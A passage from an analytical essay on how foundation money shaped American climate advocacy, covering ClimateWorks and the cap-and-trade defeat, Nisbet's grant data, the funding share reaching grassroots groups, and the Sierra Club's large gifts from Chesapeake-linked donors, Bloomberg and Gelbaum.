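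It also gave the staff considerable power, because a group that displeased them could lose several donors at once. The journalist Mark Dowie alleged in 2002 that grantees who questioned the foundation's policy goals were "kept on a short lease" by warnings about their funding. If that is accurate, it comes close to movement capture. In 2007, however, Delfin and Tang examined grants by the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Packard and others and found support for local activists as well as national centrist groups. The two accounts could both be true, because a list of grants would not show whether grantees had been warned.

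Six funders, including Hewlett, Packard and the Energy Foundation, sponsored California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a strategy for climate philanthropy. The consultants interviewed experts and calculated that to keep warming below 2 degrees Celsius, the world had to cut its 2030 greenhouse gas emissions by at least 30 billion tonnes, about half the expected total. They then looked for affordable measures that would stop countries from building coal plants and other things that pollute for decades. Outside the tropical forests, they concentrated on the United States, the European Union, China and India. The measures they chose could save about 11 billion tonnes a year. Foundations were spending about $210 million a year on climate change, and the consultants thought the plan needed about $600 million more.

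The consultants' top priority for philanthropy was a legal limit on carbon emissions. For the United States, they suggested model policies, analysis of bills, education for voters, journalists and legislators, and broad coalitions for energy reform. They did not suggest building a membership that could make a senator fear losing an election. Congress was already considering several bills to limit emissions, which the consultants compared, so the foundations were backing a policy that had supporters in Washington before the plan existed.

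The next year Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation set up ClimateWorks to carry out the plan. They pledged more than $1 billion over five years, which roughly doubled the money going to emissions cuts, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). Hewlett's $500 million was the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, mostly to develop a strategy. The planners divided the world into six regions and five economic sectors and estimated the possible emissions cuts in each of the 30 squares. The plan became known as the "Sudoku". Grassroots organising does not fit easily into such a grid, because nobody can say how many tonnes of carbon a new local chapter will save.

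Pooling also makes it hard to see where a group's money originally came from. Between 2011 and 2015, seven foundations gave ClimateWorks $428.4 million to redistribute, and Packard provided 70% of it. The Energy Foundation received $155.4 million, including $76.1 million through ClimateWorks. If ClimateWorks passed on its donors' money in equal proportions, Packard was the original source of about a third of the Energy Foundation's $155.4 million. A group with grants from both ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation would have seemed to have two independent funders, even though a large part of both grants came from Packard.

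### The campaign for cap and trade

Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit and lets companies trade them, so that emissions are cut where it costs least. The American campaign centred on the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of large companies and environmental groups. USCAP published a carefully negotiated blueprint in January 2009, and the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill that June by 219 votes to 212 (Skocpol, *Naming the Problem*, 2013). Opponents then increased their lobbying and advertising, and the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, held street protests. The Senate abandoned the bill in the summer of 2010 without voting on it.

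According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), USCAP needed Republican votes because Democrats from states with coal, oil and gas usually vote against limits on carbon, and it expected its corporate members to secure them. ClimateWorks, Hewlett and Packard were among the largest supporters of the push for the bill, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020). Nisbet had earlier counted more than $368 million that the funders allied around the 2007 plan gave for climate work between 2008 and 2011. Over half of it went to 25 groups. Almost all were professional national organisations that worked by legal analysis, negotiation and compromise, and very few grants paid for grassroots organising.

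Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, asked why the same Congress that dropped the climate bill passed a major health care law. The Intercept (2021) summarises her answer, which ran to more than 140 pages, in the word "organizing". Skocpol argued that professional environmental groups had made deals in Washington but neglected to mobilise their own supporters, and that a future campaign would need to link insiders with organisations that could draw in many ordinary citizens.

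The funders accepted some criticism too. Hewlett and Packard commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' first years, which found that it lacked a clear structure, was slow to take advice and failed to attract other donors. Its author, Gayle Peterson, called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". But much of this criticism concerns ClimateWorks' management, and a better-run foundation could still have lost in the Senate.

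Other explanations for the defeat focus on the American legislative system and Republican opposition. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) points out that most legislation fails because the system has so many places to block it. The gap between Democratic and Republican voters over the threat of climate change had also doubled between 2001 and 2010. Republicans in Congress had moved even further, and former supporters of climate bills such as John McCain withheld their support. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* calls the radicalisation of the conservative movement the root of the problem and argues that business no longer had the most influence over Republicans. If so, USCAP's corporate members could not have delivered the votes it needed. Skocpol largely agrees about the cause and differs from some other critics mainly in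 asking why environmentalists were so badly prepared for it.

Conservative donors also shaped the debate. Nisbet cites research showing that libertarian-leaning foundations gave more than $550 million during the 2000s to think tanks and other groups that opposed most government regulation. That total isn't directly comparable to the $368 million from environmental foundations, because it paid for much more than climate campaigns.

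The comparison with health care is useful but not quite fair, because a Democrat from a coal state could vote for health insurance without threatening the state's main industry. Comparing the 2009 effort with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, has a similar problem. The Belfer Center's *Event Debrief* reports the political scientist Leah Stokes's view that the insider strategy of 2009 had failed to build a broad enough coalition. But the 2022 law went through the Senate as a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority, whereas the earlier bill would have needed 60 votes out of 100 to overcome a filibuster. This much lower threshold helped the 2022 law pass, and better organising may have helped too.

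The foundations probably bear some responsibility for how few people marched for the bill in 2009, since they had paid for very little organising. It is much less likely that a few years of different grants would have won 60 votes in the Senate. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, criticises the foundations but thinks it is impossible to know whether better giving would have changed the outcome.

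### What 19 foundations paid for afterwards

After the defeat, the foundations received a lot of advice, much of it contradictory. Some analysts wanted them to build a mass movement. Others wanted them to support nuclear power and carbon capture, help cities adapt to a warmer climate, or fund a wider range of approaches instead of designing detailed strategies. Nisbet's 2018 study is the fullest record of what the foundations did.

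Nisbet compiled 2,502 grants, worth $556,678,469, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015 for work in the United States. Eight of the foundations were among the nine funders allied around *Design to Win*; the ninth, the Sea Change Foundation, did not publish enough information to be included. Another three were among the country's largest environmental donors, and the other eight had distinctive interests, such as opposing fracking. Nisbet gave each grant a single main purpose, based on its description and on what the recipient and funder said about their work.

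| Main purpose of the grant | Amount (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy and efficiency policies | $140.3 | 25.2% |
| Climate communication, media and mobilisation | $92.4 | 16.6% |
| Climate policy, local projects and adaptation | $91.4 | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6 | 13.0% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 | 12.5% |
| Renewable energy communication and mobilisation | $46.6 | 8.4% |
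| Public transport and clean vehicles | $21.0 | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon technologies | $10.5 | 1.9% |
| Communication and mobilisation on fracking | $9.0 | 1.6% |
| Communication and mobilisation on the fossil fuel industry | $3.5 | 0.6% |

Renewables and efficiency still received the most money, a third of the total if we include grants for promoting them to the public. But carbon pricing, the consultants' top priority in 2007, had almost disappeared. In five years the 19 foundations gave about $740,000 to promote carbon taxes or emissions trading, little more than 0.1% of the total. They put more into regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency, which did not need a vote in Congress, and into states and cities. In this case, funding followed politics. The foundations had helped make carbon pricing central to the movement's work, but they abandoned it once Congress had.

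They also gave more to mobilisation, as Skocpol and others had urged. Nisbet's figures for public mobilisation, activism and organising on climate, renewables, fracking and the fossil fuel industry add up to about $43.5 million, or 7.8% of the total. However, $10 million of this went to the Nature Conservancy, a very large conservation charity, to mobilise voters, and about $16 million went to the Partnership Project, which coordinates campaigns for the major environmental groups. Without these grants, the share falls to about 3%. Much of the rest did reach smaller groups. For example, the McKnight Foundation gave $3.3 million to a Midwestern network of more than 150 organisations that campaigned against coal plants and for renewable energy standards.

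The 19 foundations gave very little to the most visible protest campaigns of the period, which drew tens of thousands of people. They gave $155,000 specifically to oppose the Keystone XL oil pipeline and other oil and gas transport, and $1.3 million to the campaign for universities, churches and other institutions to sell their fossil fuel shares. Nisbet notes that general grants, other foundations or individual donors may have paid for some of the campaigning, but on these figures large foundations can't have set off the protests. Grants had mostly followed protest in the civil rights movement too.

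Nisbet reports that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the paper's totals for them add up to $230.4 million, or 41%. In the earlier count, 25 groups had shared over half. The grants may therefore have become a little less concentrated after the defeat, although the difference could be due to the two counts covering different foundations. The Sierra Club was the largest recipient, mainly because of grants from Bloomberg's foundation and MacArthur for its campaign against coal.

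Counted separately, the 19 foundations were a fairly diverse group of funders. Squaring and adding their shares of the money gives an index of 0.09, equivalent to about 11 equal funders. But eight of them had worked from the same plan and together gave 61% of the money. Counting those eight as one funder raises the index to 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 equal funders. The true index must be somewhere between the two, since the eight did not always act together. The Kresge Foundation, for example, was one of the eight and gave more than half of the grants for climate work on behalf of low-income and minority communities.

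Nisbet's totals leave out foundations' block grants to ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, which also distorts the ranking. Packard therefore comes tenth, with $23.5 million, even though it gave ClimateWorks almost $300 million over the same years. ClimateWorks spent much of its budget abroad, however. Some records are missing, including those for three of ClimateWorks' five years, so Nisbet expects the true sums were substantially larger.

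### Nuclear power and carbon capture

None of the 2,502 grants promoted nuclear power or paid for work to make it cheaper. The Park Foundation gave $175,000 to groups that opposed it on grounds of cost and safety. Carbon capture and storage, which separates carbon dioxide from power plant exhaust and buries it, received $1.3 million, or 0.2% of the total. Hewlett gave most of that to one Midwestern institute.

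Nisbet is unlikely to have missed the grants, because the search terms for the foundations with searchable databases included both "nuclear" and "carbon capture". The coding may hide a little support, since it gave each grant only one main purpose and $52 million went to "clean energy" in general. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that argued for investment in a wider range of technologies, also received $10.3 million for various purposes. But these are small exceptions at a time when several expert projections gave both technologies an important role in cutting emissions.

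The foundations were following their plan, *Design to Win*, on nuclear power. It mentioned nuclear among the measures the world would need, but called it a "polarizing option" and left it out of the recommendations for donors. The foundations departed from the plan on carbon capture, which it recommended speeding up because China and India were bound to build more coal plants. The failure of cap and trade may have contributed. The consultants had expected a carbon price to make capture attractive to power companies, which without one would have to pay for the technology and get no return. But the consultants had also urged foundations to press for government support, which did not depend on a carbon price.

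Channeling doesn't explain this gap, because nuclear power and carbon capture appealed to think tanks, engineers and centrist politicians, the kind of professional insiders these foundations liked to fund. The foundations passed over this moderate strand because of the technologies its supporters wanted to build. A donor can evidently narrow a movement through its view of the problem as well as its preferences about tactics.

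The two main criticisms of the foundations also lead to conflicting advice. Skocpol wanted a mass movement strong enough to overcome conservative opposition. Other analysts, whose arguments Nisbet reviews, thought the foundations had made compromise less likely by leaving out technologies that many conservatives supported. Nisbet himself thinks campaigns against pipelines and fracking probably deepened the division between the parties. A foundation that followed both kinds of advice could have paid one grantee to promote carbon capture and another to oppose it as a distraction. NCRP, the watchdog group whose figures appear below, reports that movement groups regard a related technology, removing carbon dioxide from the air, as a "false solution".

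Foundation leaders have mostly replied that they learned from the early years. Larry Kramer, then Hewlett's president and a member of ClimateWorks' board, told Inside Philanthropy in 2020 that few organisations in philanthropy had adapted so nimbly. Jonathan Pershing, a former American climate negotiator, became Hewlett's environment director in 2017. Kramer said that Pershing and other newcomers stopped asking how to cut emissions most by 2030 and asked instead where the world needed to end up. ClimateWorks and its funders changed their goal to net zero emissions by 2050, and Kramer recalled realising that there were "whole areas we haven't been focusing on". ClimateWorks then began working on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Nisbet had already noticed a small change at Hewlett, which from 2016 gave $850,000 to a group interested in carbon capture, advanced nuclear power and other ideas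 that might appeal to the centre-right.

Kramer more or less concedes in reply that the first plan was too narrow. A stronger defence is that concentrating on renewables worked. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018), despite its title, credits the Energy Foundation with laying the groundwork for renewable energy policies in 29 states. Nisbet thinks the approach these funders pursued for decades produced many of the market forces now driving renewable energy. The insider strategy that failed in the Senate worked much better with state legislatures and utility regulators, and a donor looking at those results in 2011 had good reason to continue.

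### How much reaches grassroots groups

Several organisations have tried to measure the share of funding that reaches grassroots and climate-justice groups. Their estimates range from almost nothing to a few per cent, partly because the organisations count different things.

The broadest count is a 2023 Yale study by Dorceta Taylor and Molly Blondell, which covered more than 30,000 environmental grants, worth nearly $4.9 billion, that 220 foundations made between 2015 and 2017. Inside Philanthropy's *New Study Underscores Longstanding, Persistent Biases in Green Grantmaking* summarises the results. Organisations with yearly revenue of $20 million or more received over half the money, while those with less than $1 million received under 4%. The Sierra Club received several times as much as all the environmental justice groups combined.

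The same article cites the figure that campaigners quote most often. A study by Building Equity and Alignment for Environmental Justice found that 1.3% of the money from leading climate foundations supported environmental justice. Only 9% of that 1.3%, or about 0.1% of the total, went to groups that focus on environmental justice. The rest of the justice money presumably went to organisations with a broader mission. The 1.3% figure may help show whether foundations care about the subject, but the 0.1% figure is a better measure of whether they are building up a separate strand.

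In 2025, the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP) classified 491 organisations that had received grants from ClimateWorks between 2015 and 2023. About 1% of the money went directly to frontline organisations, which NCRP defines as groups that are led by, or mainly serve, the communities most affected by climate change and are accountable to them. Including larger groups with some connection to those communities raised the share to 4%. NCRP is campaigning for ClimateWorks to give frontline groups at least 25%, so it has a reason to stress the narrower definition, though it published both figures.

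In Nisbet's data, grants for climate work on behalf of low-income and minority communities came to $16.2 million, or 2.9% of the total. Adding energy improvements for low-income households and efforts to involve minority groups in climate and energy debates raises the share to 8%. Both figures include grants to any kind of organisation.

| What counts | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with revenue under $1 million | Environmental grants by 220 foundations, 2015–2017 | Under 4% |
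| Environmental justice work by any group | Grants by leading climate foundations | 1.3% |
| The same work by groups that focus on it | The same grants | About 0.1% |
| Frontline groups | ClimateWorks' grants, 2015–2023 | About 1% |
| Frontline groups and others connected to them | The same grants | 4% |
| Climate work for low-income and minority communities | Climate and energy grants by 19 foundations, 2011–2015 | 2.9% |
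| That work, plus household energy and minority engagement | The same grants | 8% |

A group's size is a poor guide to its politics, since a group with a $500,000 budget may be fighting a neighbourhood refinery or restoring a salt marsh. The totals also cover different things. The Yale study includes all environmental giving, about 24% of which went to conservation. ClimateWorks spends most of its money outside the United States, and by its own figures only 12% supported American work in 2020, so its 1% is not a finding about American movements.

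Regranting can make the true grassroots share higher than it looks. NCRP did not track the money that intermediaries received from ClimateWorks and passed on, some of which may have reached frontline groups. In Nisbet's data, $18.3 million, or 3.3% of the total, went to two intermediaries that fund smaller organisations, many of which campaign against the fossil fuel industry. A count of direct grants would attribute all of that money to the intermediaries.

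The denominator can matter as much as the definition. NCRP cites a ClimateWorks report in which $175 million went to "other" strategies in 2023, a category that includes climate justice and several unrelated things. NCRP divides this by all climate giving, which ClimateWorks estimated at $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion, to get 1.1% to 1.8%. But that total includes gifts by individuals, while ClimateWorks' breakdowns by purpose seem to cover only foundations. Its later figures imply that foundations gave about $4.6 billion in 2023, which would make the $175 million 3.8% of foundation giving.

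NCRP also quotes an Environmental Grantmakers Association finding that 3% of environmental grantees received half of all climate money in 2021. This share of recipients measures how concentrated the grants were, but doesn't show who the other 97% were.

All of these measures are below a tenth of the money, and groups rooted in the affected communities probably receive no more than a few per cent directly. That fits the pattern Jenkins and colleagues found up to 2000, when strands outside the mainstream received a little over 5%. The small share doesn't prove that foundations are suppressing these strands, because volunteer groups may need less money than research institutes, and some prefer not to depend on foundations. But access seems to be a problem. Edouard Morena, who has written a book on climate philanthropy, told Inside Philanthropy that the funders form a closed network in which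 an applicant has "to be validated by everyone, basically".

Kramer gave an example of how such a network sustains itself. After its overhaul, ClimateWorks kept funding related organisations because its leaders thought these groups would not otherwise "play ball" and share information. The grants proved unnecessary for this, and ClimateWorks began to scale them back.

### Growth, pledges and departures

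Climate philanthropy has grown substantially since the cap-and-trade campaign. The original partners were giving about $200 million a year in 2008. Foundations gave between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion in 2019 and $6 billion in 2024, 30% more than in 2023 (Menon and Dooley, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, 2026). ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individual donors together gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024. That was about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving worldwide.

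With growth on this scale, a strand can receive a smaller share of the funding and still have far more money than before. If grassroots groups had received 5% of $200 million in 2008, they would have had $10 million, whereas 1% of $6 billion would be $60 million. A group that wants to hire organisers is better off with the $60 million, but the share may matter more if it is competing with the large national groups for attention and influence.

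Foundations have made several promises to change. Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* reports that 29 of them pledged $4 billion over five years at a 2018 climate summit, but the pledge was for cutting emissions and moving to clean energy in general. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, many national foundations turned from federal policy toward building movements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Urged to Stay Focused on Climate Change*. In July 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, ClimateWorks promised to diversify its grantees and put more money into the racial and social justice parts of its programmes.

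These promises have produced some new programmes. By 2023 ClimateWorks had a $4 million fund for justice and inclusion, and it has put $20 million into helping workers and communities through the move away from fossil fuels in India, South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. It is harder to tell whether the grassroots share has risen, because NCRP's 1% is an average over 2015 to 2023. The share could have risen after 2020, though a large rise in the last three years would probably have pulled the average up. The new billionaire donors have not obviously changed the pattern. Inside Philanthropy names Jeff Bezos and MacKenzie Scott as notable exceptions, but concludes that most of the new money has gone to the same cities and kinds of organisation as the old.

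Some large donors have since left. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *An Influx of Climate Cash* reported in June 2026 that many philanthropists were backing away from climate giving, though Michael Bloomberg had just announced $590 million in new environmental commitments. In the same month, ClimateWorks wrote that early signs pointed to steady or rising climate funding in 2025. Both may be right, because a few very large gifts can keep the total up while many smaller donors leave. The field would then have as much money but depend on fewer people. However, ClimateWorks took those early signs from surveys and interviews, before it had full data, and an organisation that exists to encourage climate giving has some reason to sound hopeful.

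Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation founded by Bill Gates, is the clearest case of a funder withdrawing. It closed its climate programme in March 2025, according to an article quoted in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025). Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, responded by providing $3.5 million, the main funding to launch a new organisation called the Innovation Initiative. Breakthrough Energy had been a prominent supporter of new low-carbon technologies. The older foundations had given almost nothing to this area between 2011 and 2015, which left it vulnerable when a newer donor lost interest. Founders Pledge's climate fund could help one organisation start up, but its $40 million for 2025 was less than 1% of what foundations had given to climate work the year before.

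## The Sierra Club and the origins of its largest gifts

The Sierra Club, founded by the naturalist John Muir in 1892, is the largest recipient in Nisbet's count of climate grants. It also has hundreds of thousands of members who pay dues and elect its board. Since 2000 it has received tens of millions of dollars from each of three sources: David Gelbaum, who made a fortune in hedge funds; people and companies connected with Chesapeake Energy, a natural gas producer; and Michael Bloomberg, who owns a financial data company. The last two sources both funded the Club's campaign against coal power, so the Club is a good case for examining whether the source of money matters apart from its amount.

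### Dues, ballots and chapters

Members can vote for the national board and are linked to a local chapter. The Club still advertises these benefits in a membership drive reported by *Media Monitor* (2026). The board has 15 seats, five of which come up for election each year. The Club's leaders put some candidates on the ballot, and others get on it by collecting signatures. A petition can also put a policy question to the whole membership. The Club had 63 chapters in 1998. Chapters campaign on state and local matters, but the national office expects them to keep to Club policy.

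Large donors often give to the Sierra Club Foundation, a separate charity, and the Club then applies to it for grants. Carl Pope, the Club's executive director until 2010, said in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Candidates Fault Sierra Club Finances* (2004) that this arrangement meant he did not have to name the donors. Most of the directors elected by members did not know who had given the largest gifts.

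The Club also came to rely more on such gifts. Paid membership fell from 714,000 in 2005 to 616,000 in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group's direction*. Pope, who was leaving the Club, told the paper that individual donations to membership organisations had fallen after the September 2001 attacks, "so we became more reliant on money that came with strings".

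### Gas money for a campaign against coal

The campaign, later called Beyond Coal, began in 2002 with three people. It mainly challenged the permits of proposed power plants, and the board made it national in 2006 in response to a survey of members (MinnPost, 2015). Donors linked to Chesapeake first gave money in 2007, so their gifts can't explain why the Club began opposing coal. Gas competes with coal to supply power stations, so Chesapeake had an obvious reason to support a campaign that was already succeeding.

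The Club kept the gifts secret until Time magazine revealed them in February 2012. Walsh (2012), in *How Sierra Club Took Millions From Gas Industry*, put them at over $25 million between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, Chesapeake's chief executive. In the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, Michael Brune, who succeeded Pope in March 2010, gave the total as more than $26 million. That is roughly $7 million a year, a little under a tenth of the $80 million budget GreenBiz (2011) reported for the Club.

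It is harder to tell whether the money affected the Club's view of gas. Brune wrote that the board had decided, as the coal campaign was gearing up, that gas "might play a necessary role" in replacing coal. He placed the first gifts in the same period but did not say which came first. In December 2009, more than two years before the disclosure, Dow Jones reported that the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council also backed gas as a "bridge fuel" until renewables were ready. The Environmental Defense Fund's leaders told the New York Times that they took no donations from corporate partners (Barringer, 2012, *Answering For Taking a Driller's Cash*), so an environmental group could evidently come to support gas without a gas company's help.

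The gifts may still have kept the Club there longer. Pope travelled the country promoting gas, sometimes alongside McClendon, while chapters in the drilling areas were turning against hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which releases gas by forcing water and chemicals into rock. The New York chapter set up a task force after hearing from worried members in 2008, and in October 2009 it called for a ban. Burger (2012), one of the task force's leaders, says in *Fracking* that national officials called the resolution inconsistent with Club policy and told the chapter not to discuss it publicly. That November the chapter sent a delegation to San Francisco and found that most directors knew very little about fracking. The others thought strict regulation would be enough.

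Pope openly acknowledged the disagreement, telling Dow Jones he was sure that members in the drilling areas, who he estimated were 20% of the total, would be unhappy. He thought that many of the people complaining about drilling were burning fuel produced elsewhere, often with more environmental damage.

The policy began to change while the money was still coming in. On 21 December 2009 the board resolved to oppose any drilling that fell short of best practice, even where the law allowed it, and allowed chapters to fight badly sited projects. Brune met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days of starting work. According to Burger, the Club soon stopped calling gas a clean fuel and removed the word "bridge" from its energy policy. In August 2010 the board accepted Brune's recommendation to refuse gifts from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. The Club says it gave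 up another $30 million the donors had promised. Barringer reports that its income from dues and donations had already fallen from $56 million to $39 million the year before.

If Chesapeake had bought the Club's position, the Club should have changed its mind only once the money stopped. In *Not so strange bedfellows*, the nuclear power advocate Rod Adams (2012) suspects that the money influenced Brune too, and points out that in November 2010 Brune was still saying gas had a "relatively lighter footprint than coal or oil". But by then the Club had been refusing Chesapeake's money for three months, so the remark is better evidence that the Club's leaders had believed what they said about gas all along.

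The gifts may still have influenced the club. The decisive change came with a new director, and we can't know whether Pope, who had worked closely with McClendon, would have made it. A gas company may also have benefited from the New York chapter keeping quiet in the autumn of 2009, when the state was writing its drilling rules, even if nobody at the company asked for that. The money's most likely effect was to make the national office slower to listen.

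The secrecy did more visible damage than the money. In the last week of January 2012, two West Virginia activists, Beth Little and Jim Sconyers, heard a rumour about the gifts and e-mailed Brune. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012), his reply began "We do not and will not take any money" from Chesapeake. The club was no longer taking the company's money, but it had done so in the past, and Time published the story within days. Brune told the New York Times that he had realised in 2010 that the information would be controversial, and that he and the board decided to concentrate on changing their policy on gas and on gifts.

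In an angry reply published by Common Dreams (2012), activists living above the gas fields asked whether someone who truly wanted to atone would seek credit for turning down the extra millions. That May, the Club intensified its gas campaign and renamed it "Beyond Gas", according to a National Journal article quoted by Russell (2012) in *The Sierra Club Is Not A Fan of Natural Gas Development*. The Club therefore took its toughest position on gas after the disclosure, when it needed to repair its reputation.

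Disclosing the source of a gift can also weaken a group's work, even when the donor has no influence on its conclusions. Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group told Barringer that his organisation had taken money from trial lawyers for research on asbestos lawsuits and said so publicly, which made the research "less newsworthy". Groups that scrutinise AI companies while taking their money face the same difficulty.

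### Bloomberg's $50 million

In July 2011 Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, stood in front of a coal plant and announced a gift of $50 million over four years to Beyond Coal, nearly twice what the Club had received from Chesapeake's circle. His staff had been talking to the Club since 2007. According to the journalist Michael Grunwald, quoted in MinnPost, when one of them told Bloomberg that Pope planned to raise $50 million for the campaign, Bloomberg proposed to write a cheque for the whole amount and "tell him to stop fundraising and get to work". The campaign already claimed to have stopped 153 new plants by the time of the gift, so Bloomberg was clearly rewarding a position the Club already held.

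Bloomberg set conditions before giving. He asked for maps of every coal plant, details of their pollution controls and better ways to measure the campaign's success, according to a Politico report summarised by Bruno in *Michael Bloomberg's data-driven war on coal*. Grunwald writes in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that Bloomberg had always seen the Club as a group of shrill anti-capitalist radicals and insisted on a businesslike approach. These conditions didn't change the campaign's aim, but they probably favoured work with countable results, such as plant closures.

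The gift had a larger effect on the Club's balance of work. Bloomberg Philanthropies said the gift would help expand the coal campaign from 15 states to 45 and increase its full-time staff from 100 to 200. The Club employed about 600 people, so the campaign's share of the staff would rise from about a sixth to close to a third. The campaign's planned budget was $150 million over four years, or $37.5 million a year. That was nearly half of what the whole Club was spending in 2011, although the Club's total budget would also grow with the new money.

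Much of this work was legal and regulatory, far removed from picketing or leading hikes. At a 2015 hearing on an Oklahoma utility's plan to spend $700 million on its coal plants, the Club's lawyer, Kristin Henry, cross-examined an executive for 90 minutes. She asked only about the cost to customers, not about climate or health, and lawyers for Walmart and the state's hospitals echoed her arguments. Bloomberg helped pay for this work on a scale that dues could hardly have supported, but the Club had been fighting coal plants through permits and regulators for about a decade before his gift.

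The Club's move away from protecting particular wild places also predated Bloomberg's gifts. Staff and volunteer leaders had made climate change the top priority in 2005. Some members resented the results, especially in the Mojave Desert, where the Club supported solar power plants that threatened the desert tortoise. Joan Taylor, an activist for 40 years, told the Los Angeles Times that desert activists felt abandoned and that the Club should not be "beholden to big labor and big corporations". Pope answered that without saving the planet there would be no tortoises to save. Bloomberg's money paid for a much larger staff on the climate side but didn't settle the argument.

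The Club's campaign against gas is a useful test of Bloomberg's influence, because he favoured gas too. In 2012, as the Club was stepping up that campaign, he and George Mitchell, a pioneer of fracking, published an article arguing that fracking could benefit the environment if done responsibly. Bloomberg still gave Beyond Coal another $30 million in 2015. In Inside Climate News' *Bloomberg Pours $30 Million More Into Fighting Coal*, Beyond Coal's director, Mary Anne Hitt, said the disagreement did not affect the partnership. Two years later Bloomberg announced $64 million more for the Club and other organisations, according to the Sierra Club (2017).

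His preference may have had some effect on the campaign he funded. Grunwald reports that in the Oklahoma case Henry did not object when the utility proposed converting one coal boiler to gas, and that she held a strategy meeting with a gas industry group. Both decisions could equally have been good tactics in a conservative state. Beyond Coal now opposes new gas plants as well.

The two gas-friendly donors differed in what they stood to lose. McClendon ran a gas company, and a Club campaign against fracking would threaten its business. Bloomberg only disagreed with the Club about gas and could keep funding the part of its work he liked. A donor's beliefs may therefore matter less to a grantee than whether the donor would lose money if the grantee changed its position.

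The campaign still depended on Bloomberg, despite the harmless origin of his gifts. By 2015 his first gift had allowed it to add 180 staff, and Hitt said that grant was "running into its final hours". If Bloomberg had lost interest, many of those jobs would have been at risk. He gave another $30 million that year, and more than a dozen other funders, including Hewlett and MacArthur, matched it, but he still provided half of the new money.

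### Gelbaum's warning about immigration

Gelbaum's largest gifts came before either of these, and no individual had ever given the Club nearly as much. The Foundation's tax forms show anonymous gifts of $47.9 million in 2000 and $53.6 million in 2001, each more than double the total it had raised in any of the previous four years. In October 2004, *The Man Behind the Land*, a Los Angeles Times profile (Weiss, 2004), named Gelbaum as the source of the whole $101.5 million. The money allowed the Club to increase its wilderness programmes for young people tenfold and expand many other activities.

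Gelbaum, whose grandfather had fled the persecution of Jews in Ukraine, also told Weiss that he had warned Pope in 1994 or 1995 that if the Club ever turned against immigration, "they would never get a dollar from me". California was then debating Proposition 187, a ballot measure to deny public schooling and health care to illegal immigrants, and Gelbaum spent more than $180,000 opposing it. He was already a substantial donor to the Club, though not yet its largest.

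At the time of the warning, the Club had a policy of limiting immigration. In 1989 it had said immigration should be low enough to let the American population stabilise, a position Meadows (1998) traces to a 1970 resolution on population. The Club became neutral on immigration in 1996, a year or two after Gelbaum spoke to Pope. On timing alone, this is the strongest case of the three for a donor changing the Club's position.

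The members then had several chances to reverse it. In 1998 a group with more than 1,200 signatures forced a vote on calling for lower immigration, and the leaders added a competing measure in favour of neutrality. Nearly 85,000 people voted, about 15% of the members, and neutrality won by 60.1% to 39.2%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club to Remain Neutral on Immigration*. Supporters of limits included the biologist E. O. Wilson and Gaylord Nelson, the founder of Earth Day. Twenty-six of the 63 chapters had taken a position before the vote, all against limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Immigration Vote Divides Sierra Club* reported.

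The losing side then sought seats on the board. Over the following years, three supporters of lower immigration won seats, beating candidates chosen by a board-appointed committee (The Seattle Times, *Immigration dispute spawns factions, anger in Sierra Club*, 2004). More victories in 2004 could have given them and their allies a majority. A record share of the 757,000 members voted that year, more than 22%, and the leaders' five candidates each received over 110,000 votes. Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado and the best-known challenger, received 13,090 (Los Angeles Times, *Anti-Migrant Slate Rejected by Sierra Club*, 2004). In 2005 the members again rejected lower immigration limits, by 102,455 votes to 19,898.

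The voters of 1998 and 2004 could not have been trying to please Gelbaum, because they didn't know who he was. His money could have influenced them only through the leaders. The Los Angeles Times had named him by the 2005 vote, but the members had already rejected limits twice. The leaders certainly campaigned hard. In 2004 they sent an "urgent election notice" with the ballots, warning of outside groups, and one campaigner for limits said the Club's hierarchy outspent his side by 20 to 1 in 2005. Such tactics might have decided a close contest, but they probably don't explain a margin of more than eight to one.

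The leaders also had their own reasons. They were trying to win support among minority communities that suffered most from pollution, and thought a vote for limits would ruin that effort. Adam Werbach, the Club's president in 1998, had threatened to resign if the measure passed.

Pope is harder to assess. In March 2004, when Lamm and another candidate demanded to know who had given the $100 million, he denied that the anonymous donors were putting any pressure on the Club and said of the immigration debate that "they haven't said they are happy or unhappy about it". Perhaps none of them had said anything about that year's election, and Gelbaum insisted that he played no part in it. But if Gelbaum remembers correctly, Pope had known for about nine years what Gelbaum, the largest of these donors, would do if the Club changed its policy. Pope also sat with him on the board of the Wildlands Conservancy,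 a land charity Gelbaum had co-founded.

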